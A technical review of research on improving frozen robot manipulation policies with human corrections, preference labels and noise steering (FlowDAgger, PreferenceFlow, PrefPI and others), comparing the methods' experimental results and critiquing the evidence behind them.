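In a later version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) found that, on T-shirts and shorts, a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections had a lower throughput than one that also learned from unaided rollouts. The earlier version said this task had no corrections, so it is unclear how many corrections the comparison included. Amin and colleagues add that the relative value of corrections and unaided rollouts depends on the task, but that combining them generally works best.

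Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a remedy for large mistakes and for situations the robot would never get out of on its own. Taking over interrupts the robot's movement, and even experts correct inconsistently. Corrections are also a poor way to make a robot faster. On T-shirts and shorts, the policy was so close to the speed of the people who had taught it that they found it hard to correct, so Amin and colleagues collected only unaided rollouts there.

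Retraining also takes a lot of computation. One round of RECAP took about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, though this ranged from 20 to 520 hours depending on the task. FlowPRO used four graphics processors for each training run and updated the policy for 25,000 steps after every round, even when the round added only 30 corrections.

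## Robot trials in which corrections steer a frozen policy

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 avoid the drawbacks of retraining by leaving the policy's weights unchanged. Some train a small second network to choose the noise the frozen policy starts from, and others adjust how the policy turns noise into an action while the robot is running. The frozen policy still generates the movement in both cases, so corrections help most when it can already produce the right one.

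### Noise as a control input

For a given observation $s$, the initial noise $w$ determines a flow-matching policy's action chunk. If $G$ stands for the whole frozen policy, then

$$a = G(s,w)$$

A random number generator normally supplies the noise vector $w$. In the Push-T task, some noise vectors send the robot round the left of the block and others send it round the right, so a controller that picks only from the first set makes the robot always go left. This also works for a diffusion policy that doesn't add fresh noise at each step.

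*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSRL, the algorithm used in the RoboReward and Robometer trials. DSRL trains a small network, the noise policy, that maps each observation to a noise vector $w$. The learning algorithm treats the frozen policy as part of the environment. The noise policy outputs $w$, the robot moves, and a reward of 0 or 1 records whether the attempt succeeded. Training needs only the frozen policy's outputs, so it would also work on a closed model that lets users set the noise.

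On a real arm, a diffusion policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 episodes of practice with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. DSRL also raised $\pi_0$'s success at switching on a toaster from 5 to 18 of 20 attempts after 80 episodes, and at putting a spoon on a plate from 15 to 19 of 20 after 65.

Nobody has to steer the robot during this practice, but the robot has to succeed by chance before the reward is useful. The search is also large, because the noise for $\pi_0$ consists of 1,600 numbers. DSRL makes it manageable by choosing one short vector and repeating it for every step of the chunk. A human correction would save most of the search by showing a good movement directly, but the correction is an action, and the noise policy needs a noise vector to learn from.

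### Turning a correction into noise

FlowDAgger, which Murray and colleagues published in July 2026, works out which noise would have made the frozen policy produce the person's action. It starts from the finished action and undoes the Euler steps one at a time. A forward step adds $\Delta t\, v_\theta(x_k,t_k,s)$ to $x_k$ and gives $x_{k+1}$. Going backwards, $x_{k+1}$ is known and $x_k$ is not, but the velocity depends on $x_k$. FlowDAgger therefore guesses. It takes $x_{k+1}$ as the first guess for $x_k$, computes the velocity there, and uses the result to improve the guess:

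$$\text{new guess} = x_{k+1} - \Delta t \times (\text{velocity at the old guess})$$

Suppose the velocity is $v(x) = -x$ and the step length $\Delta t$ is 0.1. A forward step from 1.0 leads to $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$. To recover 1.0, the method uses 0.9 as its first guess, and the first round gives $0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99$. The second gives $0.9 + 0.099 = 0.999$, and the third gives 0.9999. Each round divides the error by ten. In general, the guesses converge if $\Delta t$ times $L$ is below 1, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the velocity changes with $x$.

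Stopping after one round leaves only a small error in this example, but the error accumulates over many steps. Ten forward steps turn a noise of 1.0 into an action of 0.349. Ten backward steps recover a noise of only 0.904 with one round per step, and 0.99999 with five rounds per step, which is FlowDAgger's setting.

Inversion accuracy also matters on a real model. Murray and colleagues used $\pi_{0.5}$ as the frozen policy and inverted a scripted expert's actions on a simulated assembly task. When they ran the recovered noise forwards, the mean squared error of the reproduced actions was 0.033 with a single backward pass and 0.0017 with five rounds per step. Noise policies trained on the single-pass targets succeeded in 59% of attempts, and those trained on the five-round targets succeeded in 87%. The frozen policy with random noise succeeded in 64%, so training on the less accurate targets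 lowered the success rate. The more accurate inversion took about half a second per chunk on one graphics card.

Once a correction has become a noise vector $w^*$, the rest is ordinary supervised learning. The noise policy $\pi^w$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\pi^w(s) - w^*\right\|^2\right]$$

Unaided successes make up half of each training batch and need no inversion, because the program has saved their noise. Without these successes, the noise policy would overfit to the few states in which someone intervened. The robot then runs with the new noise policy, the person corrects it again, and the data accumulate over rounds, as in DAgger.

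### FlowDAgger in simulation and on real robots

The main simulated comparison used twelve tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark for robot arms, with 50 extra rollouts per task for every method.

| Method | Content of the 50 rollouts | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen $\pi_{0.5}$ | – | 53% |
| DSRL | Unaided attempts with a success reward | 55% |
| Corrections learned as an offset to the action | Attempts with takeovers | 64% |
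| Corrections learned as small changes to the weights | Attempts with takeovers | 68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Complete demonstrations | 71% |
| FlowDAgger | Attempts with takeovers | 78% |

FlowDAgger was the best method on eight of the twelve tasks. The methods had equal rollout budgets but required different amounts of human effort, since fine-tuning needed a demonstrator throughout and DSRL needed only a record of successes. DSRL's small gain is consistent with its results on real robots, where it had up to 80 episodes with $\pi_0$ and up to 150 with another policy.

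Murray and colleagues also adapted Cosmos-Policy, a model that generates actions together with a prediction of what will happen next. The model has no separate path from noise to action, so they inverted the joint generation process and changed only the part of the output that encodes the action. On seven MetaWorld tasks, the success rate rose from 53% to 74%.

The real-robot trials tested each method 30 times on each task. Supervised fine-tuning apparently used the same number of episodes as FlowDAgger, all of them complete demonstrations.

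| Task | Intervention episodes | Frozen policy | Supervised fine-tuning | FlowDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 5 | 73% | 80% | 90% |
| Stack glassware | 5 | 26% | 53% | 76% |
| Push a button | 10 | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Move a slider | 5 | 36% | 43% | 66% |
| Pull a wire | 10 | 40% | 53% | 70% |
| Stack Jenga blocks | 5 | 76% | 90% | 86% |
| Pack a toolbox | 10 | 13% | 63% | 80% |
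| Insert a plug | 20 | 60% | 66% | 72% |

Average success over the eight tasks rose from 48% to 77% with FlowDAgger and to 65% with fine-tuning. With 240 attempts per method, the 12-point difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, although most of the differences on single tasks could be. The two methods tied on the button task, although the paper states that FlowDAgger won on every task except Jenga. Inserting a plug took the most corrections and had one of the smallest gains in success.

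### What happens to the other skills

To measure how much each method disturbs a policy, Murray and colleagues adapted $\pi_{0.5}$ to a hammering task in simulation and then tested it on five other tasks. Average success on those five tasks was 96% for the frozen policy, 88% with FlowDAgger, 69% with an offset added to the action, 30% with small weight changes learned from corrections, and 2% after supervised fine-tuning on 50 hammering demonstrations. FlowDAgger also improved hammering the most, from 40% to 84%.

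Although the average doesn't show it, success at pushing an object fell sharply with FlowDAgger, from 96% to 56%, while success on three of the other four tasks stayed level or improved. The original policy's weights had not changed, so the damage must have come from the noise policy, which had trained on hammering and was now choosing noise for other tasks. The damage is reversible because switching back to random noise restores the original policy exactly, but someone or something has to know which task the robot is doing to make the switch.

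The fine-tuning result is a worst case. Training a large model on a single task for thousands of steps is known to erase other skills, and engineers often mix in data from other tasks to prevent this. The comparison had no baseline with mixed data, so it shows only that steering is safer than fine-tuning without it.

### Guiding the flow with a preference score

PreferenceFlow, which Tang and colleagues published in September 2026, also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but it treats corrections as comparisons. A small network uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a score $F(s,a)$ that ranks each ten-action chunk from a takeover above the frozen policy's proposal for the same state. The network reuses the frozen policy's features from the camera images and the instruction, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret them from a few minutes of data.

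The target is the same as in DPO's derivation, the frozen policy with each action reweighted by its score. DPO trains the weights to match that target, whereas PreferenceFlow changes the sampling at run time. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \nabla_a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\nabla_a F(s,a)$$

The first term points towards actions that are likely under the frozen policy, and the second points towards actions with a higher score. The score network was trained only on finished actions, so its gradient may point in any direction while the chunk is still partly noise. This makes it risky to combine the two terms directly by adding the score's gradient to the velocity at every step of the flow.

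PreferenceFlow borrows a solution from Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, who call their method Q-guided flow, or QGF. At each step, QGF estimates the finished chunk by following the current velocity in a straight line to the end, and it takes the gradient there:

$$\hat{a} = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t,s)$$

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\left[v_\theta(x_t,t,s) + \lambda\,\nabla_{\hat{a}} F(s,\hat{a})\right]$$

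Suppose that halfway through the flow, one coordinate of the chunk is 0.4 and its velocity is 0.8. The estimated final value is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The person tended to move further, so the score at that value rises with a slope of 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, a step of length 0.1 moves the coordinate to $0.4 + 0.1 \times (0.8 + 1 \times 0.5) = 0.53$. Without the score term, it would move to 0.48.

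The exact gradient would also account for how the estimate $\hat{a}$ changes with $x_t$, but QGF omits that factor. Zhou and colleagues found in simulation that including it made the guidance more sensitive to small disturbances and lowered performance. Their version uses a Q-function, a network that predicts future reward, instead of a preference score.

The comparisons alone don't make a score safe to follow. A Bradley-Terry loss only requires the person's chunk to score higher than the robot's, and many surfaces satisfy that, including very steep ones. Tang and colleagues therefore add two penalties on the gradient. The first applies to the intervention pairs and is zero until the gradient exceeds a limit $g_{\max}$:

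$$\left[\max\left(0,\;\left\|\nabla_a F(s,a)\right\| - g_{\max}\right)\right]^2$$

The second penalty applies to any gradient near the actions in the expert demonstrations, so that the guidance fades when the robot is already acting correctly. With both penalties, the robot succeeded in 90.5% of attempts. At the same guidance strength $\lambda$, it succeeded in 15% without the first penalty and 5% without the second, and was too unstable to test without both. Reducing $\lambda$ until the robot moved stably brought success to 81% without the first penalty, 74.5% without the second and 69% without both. The frozen policy also succeeded in 69% of attempts, so the comparisons did not improve the success rate without the penalties.

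### PreferenceFlow on four insertion tasks

The trials used one Franka arm to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. The frozen policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each task. The table gives average success over 50 attempts per task.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 69% |
| PreferenceFlow with randomised labels | 63.5% |
| QGF with a Q-function trained on successes and failures | 76% |
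| FlowDAgger | 78.5% |
| Imitation of the interventions, updating the policy | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90.5% |
| Best of five samples according to the preference score | 92% |

PreferenceFlow succeeded 12 more times than imitation in 200 attempts. That is suggestive, but a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 14 such comparisons. Its lead over FlowDAgger is much more certain. QGF's result is weak evidence of how well that method works, because its Q-function was trained on 100 trajectories per task, while Zhou and colleagues used datasets with 100 million steps or more.

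All the labels favour the human chunk, so the score could just measure how closely a movement resembles a human's. Tang and colleagues suspected that something like this happens when the network processes the whole chunk at once. Letting the ten actions exchange information lowered success to 77%, so the final version scores each action separately and averages the results. The best evidence that the score measures quality is in the last row of the table, where the robot generated five chunks with the frozen policy and executed the one with the highest score. All five came from the robot, so the score must have distinguished good robot movements from bad ones.

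When the direction of the labels was randomised as a check, the guidance pushed the robot in arbitrary directions. Success fell 5.5 points below the frozen policy's, which could be chance, but it was also 27 points below the correctly labelled version's, a gap too large to be chance.

### How success grows with the number of interventions

Tang and colleagues repeated the training with fewer interventions, which gives one of the few curves of this kind from real robots.

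| Intervention episodes per task | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of takeover | 0 | 20–50 | 40–100 | 60–150 | 80–200 | 100–250 |
| Success | 69% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 87% | 89% | 90.5% |

The first ten episodes account for 9.5 points of the 21.5-point gain in success rate, and the last ten for only 1.5, or three more successes in 200 attempts. The first ten removed almost a third of the failures with less than a minute of takeover per task. PreferenceFlow passed the imitation baseline's 84.5% success rate between 20 and 30 episodes, but the baseline used 50, and nobody measured how it would have done with fewer.

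The 100 to 250 seconds of takeover yield roughly 2,500 to 7,000 pairs, but neighbouring pairs share nine of their ten human actions. Non-overlapping ten-action windows would yield only 300 to 750 pairs.

The takeovers are also a small part of the human input. Every point on the curve, including the first, relies on the 50 demonstrations per task. The second gradient penalty also uses these demonstrations, and without it the gain over the frozen policy fell from 21.5 points to 5.5. If the operator took over only when an attempt was about to fail, they had to watch about 160 attempts to collect 50 intervention episodes, because the policy succeeds 69% of the time. Someone also had to find a suitable guidance strength by trying different values on the robot.

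FlowDAgger's learning curves come from simulation. In a test with GR00T N1.7 and scripted corrections, the frozen policy put a block of cream cheese in a tray in 60% of attempts. FlowDAgger needed five episodes to match that, because its noise policy must first learn which noise works, and it came close to 100% after 20. DSRL levelled off at about 70%. These results come from a single training run, with 15 attempts for each point on the curves.

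### Why the two studies disagree

FlowDAgger beat retraining by 12 percentage points on the eight real tasks in Murray's study but lost to it by 6 points on the four in Tang's. The 6-point gap alone could be chance, but the 18-point difference between the studies is too large for that. Each team's own method came first in its own trials, as usually happens, but three differences in the set-up could explain more of the difference in results.

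The most likely cause is chunk length. In Tang's trials, FlowDAgger inverted complete chunks of 50 actions, which last 1.7 seconds, so it could not use shorter takeovers. If an operator intervenes three times in one attempt, for 1.5 seconds each, PreferenceFlow gets 108 pairs, 36 from each takeover, and FlowDAgger gets none. Precise insertion probably requires many such short corrections. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that their comparison does not isolate its effect.

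The tasks may also favour other methods. All four are insertions with tight tolerances, and plug insertion was one of FlowDAgger's weakest tasks in Murray's own trials. Inverting an action introduces a small error, which may be enough to miss a socket. However, UniSteer, a closely related method, raised the success rate for fitting a square part from 15% to 85% by learning from corrections in noise space alone. Its chunks had 16 actions and lasted about half a second, which again suggests that chunk length is a factor.

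The retraining baselines also differ, but this is a weaker explanation than chunk length. Murray's fine-tuning used new demonstrations, which contain none of the robot's own mistakes, while Tang's baseline trained on takeovers from the states where the robot was failing. By DAgger's logic, the takeovers should be more useful. In Murray's simulations, however, a method that changed the weights using corrections did slightly worse than fine-tuning on demonstrations. Giving FlowDAgger shorter chunks on the insertion tasks would test the chunk-length explanation directly.

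The disagreement concerns only success on the corrected task. Tang and colleagues did not test whether imitating the interventions damaged other skills, and Murray's results suggest it could have.

### Corrections followed by practice

A noise policy trained on corrections can then improve on its own through reinforcement learning. *UniSteer* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) converts corrections to noise with the same kind of inversion as FlowDAgger, trains the noise policy on the result, and then continues training it with a success reward. The frozen policy was a version of $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations per task. On four real tasks, average success rose from 20% to 90% in 66 minutes of training. DSRL reached 55% and DAgger 60% in the same time, with 20 attempts per task.

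In a further test on two of the tasks, the success rate was 82.5% with corrections alone, 60% with reinforcement learning alone, and 95% with corrections followed by reinforcement learning. Reversing the order gave only 80%, probably because the corrections overwrote what the robot had learned from its own practice. The spoon-picking task shows why corrections help. With DSRL, the arm kept approaching from above and almost never grasped the spoon, so it had few successes to learn from. After a few corrections, it explored lower movements and soon began to succeed.

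UniSteer also used less human steering than DAgger, which needed eight complete human trajectories in every round. UniSteer needed about one, plus a few attempts in which the person took over partway. But it still needed a success verdict for every attempt and about an hour of supervised robot time per task.

### Steering with a keyboard

The methods so far need an operator who can perform the task with the robot. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different Tang from PreferenceFlow's) need only a person who can press keys. The person presses one of six keys to show roughly where the gripper should go, another to open or close it, or a last one to leave the next move to the policy. Each keypress covers ten actions, so an episode takes at most 40 keypresses.

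A program turns each keypress into a crude straight-line movement, runs it backwards through the flow to get a noise vector, and then runs that noise forwards again. The backward pass uses ten simple steps without the repeated guesses that FlowDAgger needs. This makes it inaccurate, but the error is useful because it pulls the movement towards what the policy normally does. In the earlier example with $v(x) = -x$, an action of 0.349 comes back as 0.315, which is closer to the centre. On a real policy, a straight line towards a bowl comes back as something like the policy's own way of reaching for a bowl.

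For each of six real tasks, the researchers collected ten successful rollouts steered this way and trained a noise policy on them. The success rate rose by 60 percentage points on average, and each training run took less than a minute. A small network that imitated the same rollouts directly, without the frozen policy, failed completely. In the towel-hanging task, steering raised the success rate from 5% to 50%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 80%.

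Ten episodes contain at most 400 keypresses, so this form of correction is among those that require the least human effort in the literature. However, that count excludes failed rollouts, which also took the person's time. The method is better suited to correcting wrong choices, such as reaching for the wrong object, than imprecise movements. Keyboard steering was too coarse for hanging a roll of tape on a stand, so the researchers collected 20 ordinary demonstrations for that task and inverted those instead.

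### What a frozen policy cannot reach

In theory, noise steering can produce any movement, but the range it can produce reliably is much smaller. Lu and colleagues prove that if the velocity never changes too abruptly from one point to the next, every action comes from exactly one noise vector. But the proof does not limit how unusual that vector may be. With $v(x) = -x$ and ten steps, the action is 0.349 times the noise, so an action of 2.0 needs a noise of 5.7. Random sampling would produce a value that high less than once in a hundred million draws. The velocity network has hardly trained on such points, so its output there is unreliable.

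Tang, Chen and colleagues observed this in $\pi_{0.5}$. They inverted the policy's own actions and the actions from demonstrations of tasks it had not trained on. The unfamiliar actions produced larger, less likely noise vectors, and the policy reproduced them less accurately. They also steered the policy with an expert that solved 93.9% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark. The steered policy solved 50%, up from 30.8% without steering. Part of the shortfall comes from the deliberately rough inversion, so the 50% does not reflect the policy's limits alone.

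The size of the noise vector could serve as a warning. If a correction inverts to a noise vector far outside the usual range, the frozen policy probably can't learn it reliably, and the operator could find that out after one correction instead of 50. Wagenmaker and colleagues noted that their method provides no way to predict how much a given policy can improve, and that a policy trained on very uniform data may offer too few options.

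Choosing among samples is even more restricted. If the frozen policy produces a good chunk one time in five, five samples will include at least one good chunk 67% of the time, but only 5% of the time if it produces one in a hundred. The method's 92% success on the insertion tasks therefore suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ could already produce the right movements after its 50 demonstrations, and that the main remaining problem was selecting them. PreferenceFlow's gradient can push a chunk somewhat beyond the usual samples, but its two penalties largely serve to limit how far.

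Zhang, Sun and Xiu (2026) argue in *Beyond Noise Steering* that the initial noise affects the later stages of generation only indirectly, so they add a second learned signal to the frozen network's intermediate layers for more control. In simulation, reinforcement learning was faster with this method than with DSRL, but they have not tried it with human corrections. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that if the right behaviour lies far outside what the policy can do, FlowDAgger's inversion finds only the nearest behaviour the policy can produce, and the policy may need more data or new weights.

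## Comparisons with the full preference-based pipeline at equal feedback

A user may want something the robot never does, such as carrying a cube twice as high to clear an obstacle. An operator could demonstrate the movement, but comparisons can only rank what the robot already does. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by training in rounds. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and training moves the policy towards the best of them and a little past, so the next batch contains better attempts to choose from. The paper calls this steering beyond the initial effective support.

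They also compared PrefPI with four other methods given the same number of labelled rollouts. One of them, FDPP, runs the full preference-based pipeline. Few experiments on generative policies make this comparison directly.

### Extrapolating from the best of a batch

Each round of PrefPI has four steps:

1. The current policy makes $N$ rollouts, and a user picks the $m$ best.
2. A program adds every successful rollout to a collection that grows from round to round.
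3. One network trains on both sets. The instruction for a preferred rollout starts with a special marker, while the instructions in the collection stay as they were. The network thus learns two policies, or branches, one for each kind of instruction.
4. The robot combines the two branches by classifier-free guidance and makes the next batch.

As in RECAP, guidance takes the network's prediction without the marker and adds $w$ times the change the marker makes. At $w=0$, the robot imitates all the successes, and at $w=1$, it imitates only the preferred rollouts. Above 1, it extrapolates beyond the preferred rollouts, in the direction that separates them from the successes as a whole. PrefPI relies on this extrapolation and uses $w=5$ on $\pi_{0.5}$, whereas RECAP kept $w$ at 2.5 or below.

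Suppose the robot carries a bowl at an average height of 15 cm across all successful rollouts and 16 cm across the preferred ones. If both sets of heights follow bell curves of the same width, guidance with $w=5$ gives an average of $15 + 5 \times 1 = 20$ cm, even if no rollout has come near that height. The next selection then starts from this 20 cm average.

### The argument that stronger guidance cannot hurt

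Rho and colleagues assume that the user ranks rollouts by a hidden utility $U$, which nobody has to measure. Let $F(u)$ be the share of the current policy's rollouts with a utility of at most $u$. A rollout with utility $u$ is among the best $m$ if no more than $m-1$ of the other $N-1$ rollouts beat it, which happens with probability

$$g(u) = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{j}\left[1-F(u)\right]^j F(u)^{N-1-j}$$

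With two rollouts and one winner, this is $F(u)$, so a rollout that beats 90% of the policy's output wins 90% of the time. In general, fewer rollouts can beat a better one, so $g$ never falls as $u$ rises. Selection therefore preserves the user's ranking, but it doesn't measure how much better one rollout is than another.

By Bayes' rule, the preferred rollouts follow the distribution $p^+(\tau) = \tfrac{N}{m}\,p(\tau)\,g(U(\tau))$, where $p$ is the distribution of the current policy's rollouts. Guidance raises the ratio $p^+/p$ to the power $w$, which gives

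$$p_w(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,g(U(\tau))^w$$

The expected utility then changes with the guidance strength as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_w}[U] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_w}\left(U,\,\log g(U)\right) \ge 0$$

Of any two rollouts, the one with the higher utility has at least as high a $\log g$, so the covariance cannot be negative. Any positive strength $w$ therefore does at least as well as the current policy ($w=0$).

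This proof makes several idealised assumptions. The formula reweights whole rollouts, but the robot applies guidance to one action chunk at a time, and a series of better chunks may not make a better rollout. Both branches must also match their distributions exactly, although the preferred branch learns from a few dozen rollouts. The user must rank consistently, and the utility must include success if the user wants the robot to keep completing the task.

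Rho and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof compares the preferred rollouts with the current policy, while the method compares them with successes from all earlier rounds. Suppose three rounds averaged 15, 17 and 19 cm, and the preferred rollouts now average 20 cm. Guidance at $w=5$ would aim for 24 cm if measured from the current policy's 19 cm, but 32 cm if measured from the accumulated average of 17 cm. The old data preserve variety, but they probably also make the steps larger and riskier.

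Even if all its premises hold, the proof does not explain how PrefPI reaches new behaviour. In a batch of 40 with 16 selected, almost any rollout from the policy's top fifth has a $g$ close to 1, so raising $g$ to a higher power barely changes it. If utility follows a bell curve, exact guidance raises its average by about 0.95 standard deviations at $w=1$ and only about 1.1 at $w=5$. The jump to 20 cm in the earlier example comes from treating the preferred heights as a complete bell curve instead of the upper part of one. Networks that learn similarly smooth distributions can extrapolate in the same way, but only experiments can show whether the resulting movements work.

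### Measured scores in place of a user

The paper describes its feedback as human preference labels, but wherever it explains the procedure, the preferred rollouts were selected by measured scores. In the simulated experiments with $\pi_{0.5}$, a program ranked successful rollouts by quantities such as the bowl's maximum height. In the tests of existing behaviour, the label was task success. The paper also describes no human judges for the real-robot experiments, where the preferences concerned completion time, carrying height and throwing distance, all of which are easy to measure.

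The comparison is therefore equal in the number of rollouts ranked, but the ranking contains none of the mistakes or changes of mind of a human ranking. The number of rollouts also leaves out the effort of ranking them. A program can easily pick the best 20 of 50 rollouts by height, whereas a person would have to remember them all or make dozens of pairwise comparisons. There are about $4.7\times10^{13}$ ways to choose 20 rollouts from 50, so a person answering yes-or-no questions would need at least 46 answers to guarantee identifying the chosen set.

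### Five methods with 50 labelled rollouts per round

The comparison used diffusion policies trained on human demonstrations from Robomimic, with five training runs per method. In every round, each method received 50 newly labelled rollouts from its own current policy. The reward models for FDPP and DSRL, which steers a frozen policy by choosing its input noise, also trained on the new labels each round, so they could adapt to unfamiliar behaviour from the policy.

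Three tasks required new behaviour: dropping a can further to one side, moving the can faster, and taking a detour on the way to lifting a cube. In three others, the robot already succeeded about half the time and had to succeed more often.

| Method | Extra rollouts per round | New behaviour | Existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPI | 0 | Largest change on both can tasks | Among the best two |
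| Repeated imitation of preferred rollouts | 0 | Little change | Among the best two, slightly ahead on two tasks |
| DPO | 0 | Smaller change than PrefPI on all three | Behind the best two |
| DSRL | 0 | Little change | Behind the best two |
| FDPP | 50 | Largest change on the detour, no meaningful gain in speed | Much worse than the best two |

Imitation is hard to beat when the policy already produces the behaviour the user wants. Copying the successes makes them more common, and guidance at $w=1$ does exactly the same. Extrapolating beyond the successes adds little, which probably explains why imitation did slightly better on lifting the cube and moving the can.

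Imitation fails on new behaviour because the spread of the policy's existing behaviour limits how far it can improve. Suppose results follow a bell curve, and each round keeps the top 40% and the policy copies them perfectly. The average rises by 0.97 standard deviations, but the spread shrinks to 56% of its previous size, so the next round gains less. If the results form a new bell curve each time, the total gain over all rounds is only about 2.2 of the original standard deviations. In the detour task, the first policy's detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm, so perfect imitation could lengthen them by only about half a millimetre.

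On the detour task, FDPP produced a larger detour and a higher success rate than PrefPI, whose success rate fell to about 30%. Reinforcement learning may have an advantage there because it adds variety by trying noisy versions of the policy's movements, whereas PrefPI has to find a direction in rollouts that are almost identical. FDPP did better on one of only three tasks with new behaviour, which weakens any general claim that one approach is better.

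Rho and colleagues had to modify DPO before including it in the comparison. Its loss kept falling because the prediction error on rejected rollouts rose, even when the policy did not improve on the preferred ones. They capped how much raising this error could lower the loss and penalised any further increase. They did not test FlowPRO's proximal regulariser, which addresses the same problem, so the comparison leaves out one of the strongest recent direct methods.

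### Equal labels and unequal practice

Rho and colleagues suspect that FDPP did badly on existing behaviour because 50 labelled rollouts per round are too few to learn an accurate reward. But FDPP also had only 50 further rollouts per round for reinforcement learning. This gave it twice as much robot interaction as PrefPI, but it is very little for PPO. The reinforcement learning in STARE-VLA's simulations, for comparison, used at least 10,000 attempts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether FDPP did badly because of an inaccurate reward model or too little reinforcement learning.

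In a simulator, FDPP could have trained on thousands more rollouts without extra labels. Those rollouts would take days on a physical robot, so limiting them is reasonable in that setting. The result is therefore most relevant to a user who has one robot and no simulator. It is weak evidence about how many labels reinforcement learning needs when many more rollouts are practical.

The comparison also depends on whether feedback is measured in labels or in a person's time. Chen and colleagues originally trained FDPP on 1,024 labelled pairs per preference, about seven times the 150 labelled rollouts in PrefPI's main hardware result, but the two may need about the same amount of a person's time. The FDPP pairs showed single moments, so a person could label them all in roughly 51 to 85 minutes. Watching 150 rollouts of 20 seconds takes 50 minutes before any sorting.

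### Steering a large model and a real arm

Rho and colleagues also applied PrefPI to $\pi_{0.5}$, in simulation and on a WidowX arm that had to put a cube on a plate. Each round had 40 rollouts in simulation and 30 or 50 on the real arm.

| Setting | Preference | Labelled rollouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Finish faster | 400 | 25% to 38% faster |
| Simulation | Lift a bowl higher | 320 | 65% higher |
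| Simulation | Push a plate further to one side | 200 | 106% further |
| Real arm | Carry the cube higher | 150 | From 10.7 to 19.8 cm |
| Real arm | Finish faster | 150 | From 19.8 to 10.8 seconds |
| Real arm | Throw the cube further | About 420 | 4.5 times as far |

On the real arm, success stayed above 90% in most rounds. This is strong evidence that the policy can move well beyond its usual behaviour without a demonstration of the new movement. Most of the gain in height came early, and three more rounds, with 150 more labelled rollouts, added only 0.6 cm. None of the other methods ran on the arm, so the hardware trials don't show whether FDPP or plain imitation would have reached the same height.

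The count of 150 also excludes the 100 demonstrations used to prepare $\pi_{0.5}$ for the task. The model failed every time without them. The method also needs a record of whether each rollout succeeded, because it learns only from successes.

In simulation, steering further usually made the robot less reliable. Most policies still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Later rounds lowered success by 20% to 30%. A user could stop before success drops, but only if they keep checking it along with the quality they asked for.

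### Variety in the first policy

PrefPI seems able to steer a robot further safely when the robot's initial behaviour is more varied. In the cube-lifting task, where success fell to 30%, the standard deviation of the detours was 1.1% of their average. It was 6.8% in the simulated detour tests with $\pi_{0.5}$ and 27.2% on the real arm, where success remained high.

These tasks differ in many other ways, so Rho and colleagues ran a controlled test. They generated two sets of 100 demonstrations of carrying a bowl to a stove. Heights were centred on 15 cm in both sets, but ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. They trained a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy on each set and then applied PrefPI, with three runs for each.

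The policy from the wider set reached about 24 cm with more than 85% success. The policy from the narrower set reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to about 50%. Both went higher than any of their demonstrations, but the wider range allowed a larger and safer change. Deliberately varying the demonstrations could therefore reduce the feedback a user has to give later. An operator who always performs the task the same way makes the policy harder to adapt, even if every demonstration is excellent.

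### Reusing a reward model

PrefPI uses its preferred rollouts to train one policy for one preference, and every new round needs new labels. A reward model can keep scoring rollouts after people stop labelling. A comparison that gives each method 50 labels per round doesn't measure this advantage, which matters most when a company has many robots or replaces its base policy every few months.

Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, provide a good example on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their main base policy was Gemini Robotics On-Device, a closed model that outsiders can fine-tune only by submitting examples to imitate. One expert compared 100 pairs of rollouts from three tasks, and a reward model learned from them in three steps:

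1. GPT-5.5 looked at frames from each rollout and proposed 12 possible sequences of scores, following a written list of milestones and failures for the task.
2. A program chose one sequence per rollout so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's answers as possible.
3. A smaller model learned to predict the chosen scores from the images.

The researchers then kept this reward model fixed and used it to score 100 rollouts per task in each of two rounds. They automatically labeled an action chunk as positive if the reward that followed was in the top 30% among chunks that started from similar images. They trained the policy on all chunks with the label in its input, much as in RECAP. The method therefore keeps the reward model from the full pipeline but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

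The success rate rose from 93% to 100% on packing a box, from 70% to 98% on inserting a bottle, and from 53% to 96% on passing a plate from one hand to the other. Imitating the 30% of rollouts with the highest reward did about as well on the first two tasks but reached only about 84% on the third. That version discarded most failures, along with any good movements in them.

The same reward model also helped improve $\pi_{0.5}$ on all three tasks, by 6 to 25 percentage points. Picking the best rollouts by hand would have required someone to judge 600 rollouts for each base model, or 1,200 for both. The reward model needed 100 comparisons in total, not counting the two hours of demonstrations the researchers recorded for each task or the lists of milestones they wrote.

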